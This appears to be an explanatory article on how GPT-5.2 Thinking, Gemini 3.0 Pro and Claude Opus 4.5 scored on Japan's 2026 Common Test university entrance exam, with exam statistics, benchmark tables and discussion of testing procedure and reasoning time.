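# GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on Japan's 2026 university entrance exam

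## The exam, the testers and how marks are counted

The Common Test for University Admissions is Japan's national multiple-choice university entrance exam. In January 2026, the business newspaper Nikkei and LifePrompt, a Tokyo startup, gave that year's papers to three large language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. All three averaged above 90 out of 100, with GPT-5.2 Thinking five to six points ahead of the others. How much that lead means depends partly on the exam, because its papers differ considerably in length, weight and difficulty.

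### How the Common Test works

A public body, the National Center for University Entrance Examinations (大学入試センター), writes and prints the questions, marks the answers and sends the results to universities. The universities lend it question writers and run the exam halls. The 2026 exam took place on 17 and 18 January, with another sitting a week later for people who had fallen ill. The Center's rulebook for the year, *令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト実施要項* (2025), says the exam is meant to judge how well applicants have mastered the basics of high-school study and whether they have the abilities that university work requires.

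Candidates mostly choose from listed options and fill in the matching space on an answer sheet. They write no essays and show no working, so marking takes no judgement. The Center publishes the questions, the correct answers and the marks for each soon after the exam, so anyone can score a set of answers. This allowed Nikkei to report the AI results on 20 January, two days after the last paper.

Universities receive the official marks from early February. According to Báo Gia Lai's *ChatGPT đạt điểm tuyệt đối 9/15 môn kỳ thi đầu vào*, a Vietnamese press report on the AI test, 813 universities and colleges use them. After the Common Test, applicants to Tokyo or Kyoto take a second-stage written exam set by the university. Strong applicants already score high on the Common Test. The same report cites an estimate by Kawai Juku, a large chain of cram schools, that a score of 89% gave an even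 chance of admission to the University of Tokyo's Humanities I course.

### The subjects on offer and the 15 in the AI test

The 2026 exam offered 21 subjects, and candidates took the ones their chosen universities required. The table splits English into its two papers and the combined basic science subject into its four fields. The averages are the National Center's final figures of 5 February, taken from 旺文社 教育情報センター's *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), a review of the results by the education publisher Obunsha. The score rate is the average as a percentage of the marks available.

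| Paper | Marks | Minutes to answer | Human average | Score rate | Named in press reports of the AI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 200 | 90 | 116.37 | 58.2% | yes |
| Geography | 100 | 60 | 61.87 | 61.9% | yes |
| Japanese history | 100 | 60 | 62.29 | 62.3% | yes |
| World history | 100 | 60 | 60.88 | 60.9% | |
| Civics and ethics | 100 | 60 | 64.24 | 64.2% | |
| Civics, politics and economics | 100 | 60 | 63.59 | 63.6% | yes |
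| Introductory geography, history and civics (two of three) | 100 | 60 | 51.73 | 51.7% | |
| Mathematics I and A | 100 | 70 | 47.20 | 47.2% | yes |
| Mathematics I | 100 | 70 | 28.53 | 28.5% | |
| Mathematics II, B and C | 100 | 70 | 54.52 | 54.5% | |
| Basic physics | 50 | 60 for two fields | 34.68 | 69.4% | yes |
| Basic chemistry | 50 | 60 for two fields | 28.58 | 57.2% | |
| Basic biology | 50 | 60 for two fields | 36.46 | 72.9% | yes |
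| Basic earth science | 50 | 60 for two fields | 28.17 | 56.3% | |
| Physics | 100 | 60 | 45.55 | 45.6% | |
| Chemistry | 100 | 60 | 56.86 | 56.9% | yes |
| Biology | 100 | 60 | 55.01 | 55.0% | |
| Earth science | 100 | 60 | 44.29 | 44.3% | |
| English reading | 100 | 80 | 62.81 | 62.8% | yes |
| English listening | 100 | 30 | 54.65 | 54.7% | |
| German | 200 | 80 | 109.87 | 54.9% | |
| French | 200 | 80 | 111.93 | 56.0% | |
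| Chinese | 200 | 80 | 145.88 | 72.9% | |
| Korean | 200 | 80 | 140.04 | 70.0% | |
| Informatics I | 100 | 60 | 56.59 | 56.6% | yes |

Press reports name ten of the 15 subjects in the AI test. The South Korean daily Dong-A Ilbo (동아일보) names nine in its account of Nikkei's article, and Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* adds informatics. Dong-A Ilbo calls the 15 the main subjects, so the other five are probably among the remaining papers that many people took, such as Mathematics II, B and C, world history, physics or basic chemistry, rather than German or French, which had about a hundred candidates each.

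No human candidate sits 15 subjects, because the timetable allows at most two papers from geography, history and civics, two in mathematics and two in science. Applicants to national and public universities typically need eight subjects. Of the roughly 464,000 people who sat the exam, nearly six in ten took eight or more.

Physics, chemistry, biology and earth science each have a 60-minute full paper worth 100 marks and a shorter "basic" paper worth 50. Candidates who choose the basic version answer two fields in one 60-minute sitting. Most are applying for humanities courses, and some for nursing or similar subjects. The press reports list basic physics and basic biology as separate subjects, so each counts as one of the 15 despite being worth only 50 marks.

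Several of the AI models' full marks were in these basic papers, where full marks are not especially rare among human candidates. The National Center sorts the candidates in each paper into nine bands, and the top band holds about 4% of them. In basic physics and basic biology, the top band contains only people who scored 50 out of 50, so roughly one candidate in 25 got full marks. The top band starts at 82 out of 100 in Mathematics I and A, and at 171 out of 200 in Japanese. A full score in mathematics therefore puts a model much further ahead of human candidates than a full score in basic biology does.

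### What the 2026 papers asked

The Common Test emphasizes applying knowledge to unfamiliar material. History and geography questions include documents, graphs, maps and photographs, and many science questions start from an experiment or an everyday situation.

*大学入試 理科 2026 令和8年度 分析と対策* (吉田, 西 and colleagues, 2026) analyses the basic physics exam question by question. Teachers, most of them from the cram school chain Kawai Juku, wrote it for schools, and its percentages come from the chain's own follow-up survey of candidates. In the second of the exam paper's three main questions, a cart runs along a straight rail past magnets while a smartphone app records the strength of the magnetic field. Each peak in the recording shows when the cart passed a magnet. Candidates first used the peaks to work out when the cart passed and where it was moving faster, which 91% did correctly. They then picked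 the graph that the phone would record if the cart moved at constant speed. About 70% chose correctly, while about 18% picked a graph for a cart that was slowing down, perhaps because they had forgotten that the rail was smooth. After a similar item on constant acceleration, candidates read the cart's acceleration off the slope of a graph of speed against time, and about 80% got it right. The question needs no physics beyond the textbook, but every step requires accurate reading of graphs, which an AI model has to do from an image or a description of one.

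Yoshida and colleagues found the full physics paper closer in style to a second-stage exam, with long calculations and few experiments. Its average score of 45.55 was the lowest in the subject's history, including the years of the exam that preceded the Common Test. On one item about the theory of gases, 13% of candidates answered correctly, while about 40% chose the same wrong option.

Informatics I covers programming, networks, data analysis and the design of information. It joined the exam in 2025, when the average was 69.26. In 2026 the average fell to 56.59. The 2026 test had 60 answers to mark, up from 51, according to *大学入試 情報Ⅰ 2026 令和8年度 分析と対策* (加賀, 2026). Kenji Kaga, who teaches informatics at Kawai Juku, thinks the extra length contributed to the drop.

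One long question in the exam paper was about queues at a school festival. Candidates worked out a rule for how long each visitor waits, completed a program that applies it, and then changed the program to find the longest wait under different conditions. Kaga reports that between 82% and 87% of candidates in the Kawai Juku survey could fill in the rule when it was written in ordinary sentences. Only 53% to 76% could fill the gaps in the corresponding program, and only 40–45% could rewrite one kind of loop as another. Many candidates therefore understood the procedure but could not code it. Coding is one of the things language models do best, so the average human score on this exam paper is a poor guide to how hard it was for the models.

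Each human average covers only the people who chose that paper, so a high average can reflect an easy paper or a strong set of candidates. The humanities applicants who take basic biology, for example, are a different group from the future engineers who take physics. The Center can raise marks when the averages for comparable subjects differ too much, normally by 20 points or more. In 2026 the widest such gap was 11.31 points, between chemistry and physics, and the Center made no adjustments. The human averages and the AI scores are therefore both based on unadjusted marks from the published answers.

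Nikkei's article came out a day before the Center's first provisional averages, so it used an estimate for its human comparison. Dong-A Ilbo reports that estimate as about 60% across the 15 subjects and attributes it to an unnamed cram school. This is reasonably close to the final figures, as the unweighted mean of the official score rates for the ten subjects named in the table is 61.2%.

### The testers

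LifePrompt has tested AI models on Japanese entrance exams every year since 2024. It also advises companies on using AI, so it has a business interest in the results. When it published a later round of tests in April 2026, its head, Satoshi Endo, said that entrance exams had now sufficiently proved AI's intelligence and that the contest from then on would be over how companies use it, according to 황 (2026), in *2년 전엔 탈락했는데…챗GPT, 도쿄대 입시 ‘수석 합격’ 점수 받아*. Tiền Phong's *ChatGPT đạt điểm cao nhất trong kỳ thi tuyển sinh* reports that he also said firms should adopt AI with the next 10 to 20 years of their business in mind. Both remarks could serve as marketing. High scores and steep yearly gains suit LifePrompt's business, but it has no obvious reason to want OpenAI ahead of Google or Anthropic, and the ranking of the three is the result that matters most here.

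Nikkei, short for Nihon Keizai Shimbun, is Japan's main business daily. It ran the January test together with LifePrompt and published the results.

Kawai Juku is a chain of schools that prepares pupils for entrance exams and collects detailed data on their performance. Its teachers had nothing to mark in January because the exam was multiple-choice. They were needed in the spring, when the models sat second-stage exams and their written answers had to be judged by the standards applied to real candidates. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* describes Kawai Juku as a partner in that later study, alongside Nikkei and LifePrompt.

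### Score rate, overall average and reasoning model

The figures in news reports of the January test are score rates, meaning marks won as a percentage of the marks available, though the reports mostly call them "accuracy rates". 旺文社 教育情報センター's *2026年 共通テスト 小問別正答率* (2026), Obunsha's item-by-item breakdown of the exam, explains why the two can differ. They are the same on most items. For example, if 60 people in 100 answer a three-mark item correctly, the average mark is 1.8 and both rates are 60%. But some items give part marks, such as three for the best option and one for the next best. A candidate who picks the next best has a score rate of 33% on that item and an accuracy rate of zero.

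The overall average is the mean of a model's marks in the 15 subjects after each is converted to a scale of 100, so every subject has equal weight regardless of how many marks it has in the exam. Japanese has 200 marks, so losing four lowers the converted score by two points and the overall average by about 0.13. Basic physics has only 50 marks, so losing four, about the value of one item in its opening question, lowers the converted score by eight points and the overall average by about 0.53.

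Universities weight the papers differently from the overall average. Obunsha's yearly measure of the exam's difficulty covers seven papers worth 900 marks in total, with 200 each for Japanese and English and 100 for one science paper. A model that is weak in Japanese and strong in the short science papers therefore scores higher on the overall average than it would in a real application. Human candidates averaged 56.6% on Obunsha's measure in 2026, down from 59.5% the year before.

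GPT-5.2 Thinking is a reasoning model, a language model that takes extra time to write out intermediate steps before answering in order to improve accuracy. OpenAI says it can follow an argument through many steps, keep quantities consistent and avoid small errors that build up. These abilities help on much of the Common Test. In the cart experiment, the test-taker uses the peaks to find times, the times to find speeds and the speeds to find an acceleration. The answer sheet has no room for working, so a mistake at any step can lose the whole mark.

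## November and December 2025: three rival models released within a month

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released the three AI models within 23 days. When the Common Test began on 17 January 2026, the oldest model was two months old and the newest was five weeks old. Each release changed which company led on several benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models.

### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

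Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which press reports of the exam call Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 18 November 2025. Cai reported for Reuters that it came 11 months after the second generation of Gemini and was immediately added to products that earn Google money. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that this was the first time the company had put a new Gemini model into its search engine on the day of its release.

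Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on all the major models, gave Gemini 3 Pro 73 points on its Intelligence Index. VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3 claiming the lead in math, science* reported that this put Google first for the first time. Google's previous model had ranked ninth, with 60 points. Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, thought Google's lasting advantage might be that the model is "natively multimodal", meaning it handles images, audio and video as well as text.

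Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, on 24 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented it as the world's best model for coding, for operating a computer and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of the evidence was about software. For example, Opus 4.5 scored higher than any human had on a two-hour test that Anthropic gives to engineering applicants. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) interpreted the release as an attempt to win back the lead in coding from OpenAI and Google, which had both released strong coding models within the previous week. According to *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, in the newsletter The Batch, Opus 4.5 overtook Gemini 3 Pro on benchmarks of software repair and abstract puzzles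 after Gemini had led for only about a week.

### The code red and GPT-5.2

On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), citing the news site The Information, reports that Altman wanted more resources for ChatGPT and would delay other projects, including advertising. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds autonomous agents to the list of delayed projects. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

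ChatGPT was still more popular, with 800 million weekly users against 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app. But OpenAI was spending heavily and, according to Goldman, counting on raising another $100 billion. According to the memo, OpenAI would also release a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in its internal tests.

OpenAI released that model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. The company's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came out that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, outside companies had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the memo. The code red may therefore have affected the launch, but it probably had little effect on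 the model. Altman sounded calmer by then. The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3* quotes him as saying that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared, and Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that he expected to end the code red by January.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes three versions of the model. Instant gives quick answers to everyday questions. Thinking, the version given the Common Test, is the reasoning model, for work such as mathematics, coding and questions about long documents. Pro is for difficult questions where a better answer is worth a longer wait, and it costs developers 12 times as much as Thinking for the same amount of text.

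Developers can set GPT-5.2 Thinking to one of five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, according to The Batch's *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are also reasoning models with adjustable effort, although their names do not mention it.

Gemini 3 Pro's training data ran to January 2025, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.5's ran to March 2025 and GPT-5.2's to August 2025, so all three ended well before the 2026 exam.

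### Scores published at launch

The table compares the three models on five benchmarks:

- GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at graduate level, which are hard to answer by searching the web.
- ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems that human engineers have confirmed to be solvable, and the model has to write the repair.
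- MMMU-Pro has questions that combine text and images.
- CharXiv Reasoning has questions about charts from scientific papers.

All the figures are percentages reported by the developers. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from its launch post and a score table by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from its system card, a technical report that Anthropic published with the model. The rest come from OpenAI's launch post, where the two image scores are for the model without tools.

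| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.9 | 87.0 | 92.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 31.1 | 37.6 | 52.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 76.2 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 81.0 | – | 79.5 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 81.4 | – | 82.1 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking scored highest in science, puzzles and charts, Claude Opus 4.5 in software repair, and Gemini 3 Pro in questions with images. Most margins were under two points, but on ARC-AGI-2 GPT-5.2 Thinking finished 15 points ahead of Opus 4.5 and scored three times as high as GPT-5.1 had a month earlier.

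Anthropic's system card has no MMMU-Pro score for Opus 4.5 in its summary of results, but it lists 80.7% on MMMU, the original version of that benchmark, where GPT-5.1 scored 85.4%. Opus 4.5 was only about three points better on MMMU than Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68.0% on MMMU-Pro in Google DeepMind's table. Opus 4.5 was therefore probably well behind the other two models at interpreting images.

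Gaps of a point or two mean little, because each company chose its own test conditions. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 Thinking at the highest effort available. Anthropic averaged five runs, and its SWE-bench figure is for Opus 4.5 without extended thinking. Google and OpenAI both tested GPT-5.1, and their results show how much such choices matter. On CharXiv, Google reported 69.5%, while OpenAI reported 67.0% without tools and 80.3% with Python. On a test of reading screenshots, Google reported 3.5% and OpenAI reported 64.2% with Python.

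Some benchmark questions had also leaked into training data, including questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, which Anthropic had tried to filter out. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5's working ended in a sum equal to 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign that it had memorized the solution. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% on the 2025 AIME and Gemini 3 Pro 95% without tools. Either model may also have been trained on the questions and solutions, since they were public.

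OpenAI gave the most prominence to GDPval, its own benchmark of office work in 44 occupations. Expert judges rated the output of GPT-5.2 Thinking as good as or better than a professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. Kahn gives 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, GPT-5.2 scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.5 when Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test.

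### How independent testers ranked the three

Most independent testers, who run every model under similar conditions, found the three very close. On the Artificial Analysis index in December, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 73, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. In early January, Artificial Analysis substituted harder tests for three that the top models had largely mastered. On the new version, GPT-5.2 scored 50, Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* called this a three-way tie. GPT-5.2 ran at its highest effort setting, and its tests cost $2,322, compared with $1,510 for Opus 4.5 and $988 for Gemini 3 Pro.

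The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Epoch AI explains, the method fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, linking a model's general capability to the score it should get. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise as capability grows. Epoch estimates all of these together from the scores of many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The curve is nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, so a benchmark that almost every model passes or fails reveals little about which is better. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

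The table gives the index for the three models with confidence intervals in brackets. The first column is from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025. The second is from Epoch AI's later recalculation, which includes models released up to June 2026.

| Model | Data to December 2025 | Later recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5–158.4) | 153.4 (150.9–160.4) |
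| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0–157.0) | 153.8 (151.2–160.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 (146.6–152.6) | 149.6 (146.6–155.9) |

In the earlier data, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 and four ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but all three intervals overlap. In the recalculation, GPT-5.2 moved narrowly into first place, although the model had not changed. The index therefore does not reliably show which of the top two is ahead, and Opus 4.5's third place is only moderately certain. Epoch estimates that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so even the four-point gap equals only about three months of progress.

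Other rankings disagreed about the order. Mowshowitz collected many of them soon after GPT-5.2 came out:

- On LiveBench, a broad set of tests, Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 was behind both.
- The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on text, then GPT-5.2, then Opus 4.5.
- The testing company Vals AI had GPT-5.2 just ahead of Opus 4.5, by 64.5% to 63.7%, with every other model well behind.
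- The official SWE-bench site had Opus 4.5 at 74.4%, Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% and GPT-5.2 at 71.8%. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.2 had been 80.0%.

Mowshowitz recommended GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 for problems that need a lot of hard thinking, and Claude Opus 4.5 for most everyday questions. For coding, he suggested trying both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. He found GPT-5.2 "rather slow", as did several of the users he quotes. Willison thought new models were becoming harder to tell apart.

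### What the results suggested for a school exam

All three models could answer roughly nine in ten graduate-level science questions, so anyone who knew these results would have expected all three to score well on a high-school exam, with differences that depended on what each subject required.

MMMLU is the closest of these benchmarks to the Common Test for questions in Japanese. It uses multiple-choice questions to test general and academic knowledge in several languages. Anthropic lists Gemini 3 Pro at 91.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 90.8%, and OpenAI reports 89.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These differences are too small to be strong evidence of which model is better, since the two companies' figures for GPT-5.1 differ by 1.5 points.

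History and geography also depend on remembering facts, which favored Google. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports a test of factual recall in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash answered 54% and 51% of questions correctly, compared with 43% for Opus 4.5. When the Google models did not know an answer, they usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. This is a serious fault in a research assistant, but it does no harm on the Common Test, where a wrong answer is scored the same as a blank.

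GPT-5.2 Thinking had a slight advantage over Gemini 3 Pro in calculation, based on their AIME scores. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists scores of 91% for Gemini 3 Pro and 86% for Opus 4.5 on a set of practice problems for the same competition. Common Test mathematics is much easier than the AIME, so all three could be expected to come close to full marks.

The three models were most likely to differ noticeably on questions with maps and graphs. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking were about equal at reading images and charts. Claude Opus 4.5 was probably weaker, so it looked likely to finish third, losing marks on questions like the one about the cart and the magnets. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a large lead over Gemini 3 Pro only on abstract puzzles and office work, which do not resemble a school exam, so there was no strong reason to expect it to beat Gemini 3 Pro by more than a point or two.

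## January 2026: how the test was run and the overall result

GPT-5.2 Thinking beat Gemini 3.0 Pro by 5.5 points on the Common Test, although the benchmarks of the previous two months had suggested a lead of a point or two at most. The exam may have suited it better than the benchmarks did. GPT-5.2 Thinking also took two to three times as long to answer, and LifePrompt may have chosen settings that favored one model over another.

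### How LifePrompt and Nikkei ran the test

The fullest press account of Nikkei's article is in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo (세계일보). The table combines it with the other reports.

| Part of the procedure | What the press reports give |
|---|---|
| Questions | 15 main subjects from the exam of 17 and 18 January |
| Date of the test | Not stated, but no later than 20 January |
| Form of the questions (text or image) | Not stated |
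| Prompt | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | Not stated |
| Web search | Blocked |
| Time limit | Yes, apparently the exam's own |
| Number of attempts | Not stated |
| Marking | Not stated, but the official answers were public |

*ChatGPT Gets Full Marks In 9 Japan Unified University Entrance Exam Subjects* (2026), a Kyodo story carried by Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, reports that web search was blocked. It mentions only ChatGPT, but LifePrompt presumably treated the other two models the same way, as it did in its later tests. The block kept the models from looking up the published answers, and their training data ended months before the exam, so contamination is very unlikely to explain any of the scores.

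The models must have received at least some of the questions as images, because O.D. reports in *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* that they read regular shapes and graphs correctly but lost marks on world maps. 황 reports that LifePrompt converted the PDF question papers into images when it gave the same three models the Tokyo and Kyoto exams. *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores*, in The Straits Times, says LifePrompt counted ChatGPT's Common Test marks toward the totals, so it may well have prepared both sets of questions in the same way. An image of a page has no text that software can copy, so the model has to read every character, number and axis label itself. This would have been a handicap for Claude Opus 4.5, probably the weakest of the three at interpreting images.

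Reasoning effort is probably the most important missing detail. All three models let users adjust it, so each model's score could have varied with the setting. It is also unclear whether LifePrompt used the ordinary chat apps or the API, and whether it entered a whole exam paper at once or one question at a time. A model given the whole paper can use a passage or diagram from an earlier question, but it also has more text to process.

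The number of attempts matters because language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored full marks in both of the main mathematics papers in LifePrompt's test, but *AIも間違えた2026共通テストの問題*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, describes another trial in which ChatGPT-5.2 fell short of full marks on mathematics from the same exam. The magazine may have used another version of the model or a lower effort setting, or the difference may just be due to chance.

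Testing models more than once can change their ranking. In *User-Grounded Fidelity Probes*, Higashida tested three Claude models of the same generation at Osaka University on a task with several layers of difficulty. The more powerful models seemed to get further on a single attempt, but the difference disappeared after five attempts each.

LifePrompt had time to repeat its test. Even if GPT-5.2 Thinking had needed an hour for each of the 15 subjects, one pass would have taken 15 hours, and several passes could have run at once. None of the press reports mentions repeats, but Segye Ilbo gives GPT-5.2 Thinking 96.5% for English, which isn't a possible score for one attempt at the reading paper because it is marked out of 100 in whole marks. The figure could be the mean of two attempts, or of the reading and listening papers.

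Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, gave parts of South Korea's entrance exam to three AI products in November 2026. Jung warns that the test was not a controlled ranking, because timings, settings and use of tools differed. LifePrompt controlled the tools better by blocking web search, but the timings still differed, and nobody outside the project can repeat the test exactly without the settings.

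### The overall averages

| | Overall average | Marks lost per subject | Marks lost over 15 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 96.9 | 3.1 | about 46 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 91.4 | 8.6 | about 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 91 | about 9 | about 135 |
| Human candidates (estimate) | 58.1 | 41.9 | about 630 |

The exact figures for Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking come from *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026), a short news item. Gemini 3.0 Pro lost an average of 8.6 marks per subject and GPT-5.2 Thinking lost 3.1. GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in nine subjects and lost an average of nearly eight marks in each of the other six. According to Bernama, ChatGPT had never achieved a full score in LifePrompt's earlier tests.

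Universities add up the marks a candidate wins, and on that count GPT-5.2 Thinking's 5.5-point lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro is small compared with the 33 points between Gemini 3.0 Pro and the average candidate. Marks lost are the better measure for someone who has to find and correct a model's mistakes, and GPT-5.2 Thinking would leave that person roughly a third as much to correct as Gemini 3.0 Pro would.

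Press reports give only a rounded average of 91% for Claude Opus 4.5. The exact figure could be anywhere from 90.5% to just under 91.5%, so Claude may have been almost a point behind Gemini 3.0 Pro or level with it. The rounded figures are precise enough to determine first place, but not the order of second and third.

Kawai Juku estimated the human average, which Segye Ilbo rounds to 60% and O.D. gives as 58.1. Segye Ilbo also names two subjects in the AI test that other reports leave out: physics, and Mathematics II, B and C. Adding them lowers the mean of the official score rates from 61.2% to 59.3%, which is closer to 58.1.

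In LifePrompt's 2024 test, ChatGPT scored 66%, Claude 51% and Gemini 43%. By 2026, scores had risen and the gap between the highest and lowest had narrowed from 23 points to about six.

Some of that narrowing was unavoidable, because models that all score above 90 cannot be more than ten points apart. Measured by marks lost, ChatGPT's advantage over Gemini grew. In 2024 Gemini lost 1.7 times as many marks as ChatGPT (57 in every 100, compared with 34), and in 2026 it lost 2.8 times as many. The comparison between years is rough, because Bernama gives ChatGPT's 2024 score of 66% as its score in the subjects that applicants to the University of Tokyo's Humanities I course usually take. The 2024 figures may therefore cover fewer than 15 subjects. In 2026 ChatGPT scored 97% both in those subjects and across all 15.

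AI scores this high are recent. In 2011, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) began trying to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. According to Toyo Keizai, the institute gave up on that goal in 2016, when the program had an overall deviation score of about 57. Japanese schools use deviation scores to compare pupils, with the average set at 50 and one standard deviation equal to 10 points. If marks follow a bell curve, a score of 57 is higher than about three quarters of candidates' scores but well short of what the university requires.

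### Answering times

Nikkei timed the models from when the questions were entered to when the answers appeared. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took about four minutes on their quickest subjects and about 20 minutes on the slowest, mathematics and Japanese. GPT-5.2 Thinking took two to three times as long.

Human candidates have 70 minutes for each of the main mathematics papers and 90 for Japanese, so GPT-5.2 Thinking probably finished within the limit even at its slowest. The other two models left most of their time unused, with about 50 minutes to spare in mathematics.

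Time is an imperfect measure of how much a model reasons. A slower model may be writing more, but it may also be larger and take longer to produce each word, or its servers may be busy. The number of words or the cost of the computation would be a better measure, but the press reports give neither. GPT-5.2 was also the most expensive of the three to run on the Artificial Analysis index, so it was plausibly slower in the exam mostly because it did more work.

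### Why longer reasoning can raise accuracy

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word, and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece. If it answers immediately, it has to solve the whole problem with the computation for a few pieces. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it does more computation in total and can use each result in the next step.

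Extra time also allows checking. Suppose a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole problem right with probability

*p*ⁿ

If the model has a 98% chance of getting each step right, it answers a ten-step problem correctly 82% of the time. If it checks its work and catches half its mistakes, its success rate rises to 99% per step and 90% for the whole problem. Small improvements per step so matter most in long calculations, such as those in Common Test mathematics and physics.

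Another approach is best-of-N, described in lecture slides by NII (2025), in which a model writes several answers and a person or another AI system picks the best. The slides use the example of an essay question on the fall of the Roman Empire. For a multiple-choice question, the simplest way is to pick the most common answer. If a model is right 70% of the time on one attempt and its errors are independent, taking the majority answer from three attempts is right 78% of the time, and from five attempts 84%. A reasoning model can do something similar within a single answer by solving a problem in two ways and comparing the results.

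Developers also train models to use the time well, through a form of reinforcement learning. They reward the model for correctly solving problems that have a definite answer, such as mathematics and coding tasks. Models often learn to write longer working as training goes on, which NII illustrates with the average length of output from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

None of this helps much when a model makes the same mistake every time. If it misreads the shading on a map, it will probably misread it on the second and third attempts, and a majority vote will pick the wrong answer. More reasoning also can't supply a historical date that the model never learned. Even in subjects that suit reasoning, the gains can be small once scores are high. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reports 93.2% for the slower GPT-5.2 Pro, less than a percentage point above GPT-5.2 Thinking.

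### Rankings at equal and unequal time

The January ranking compares GPT-5.2 Thinking after a long time with Gemini 3.0 Pro after a short one. Write GPT(*t*) and Gemini(*t*) for the overall averages that the two models would reach if each spent time *t* per subject. If GPT-5.2 Thinking took three times as long, its lead has two parts:

GPT(3*t*) − Gemini(*t*) = [GPT(3*t*) − GPT(*t*)] + [GPT(*t*) − Gemini(*t*)]

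GPT-5.2 Thinking's 5.5-point lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro combines what it gained from its extra time with the lead it would have had at equal time. LifePrompt and Nikkei measured only the total. If the extra time added two points, GPT-5.2 Thinking would lead by 3.5 at equal time. If it added six, Gemini 3.0 Pro would be half a point ahead. A six-point gain would be large, but the January figures do not rule it out.

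Whether the models should be compared at equal time depends on the purpose of the comparison. The Common Test gives every candidate the same time limit and no credit for finishing early, so GPT-5.2 Thinking won fairly under the exam's rules. Those rules would also have let Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 work two or three times as long as they did. The extra time might have gained them several points, or almost none if their mistakes came mainly from misread maps and missing facts.

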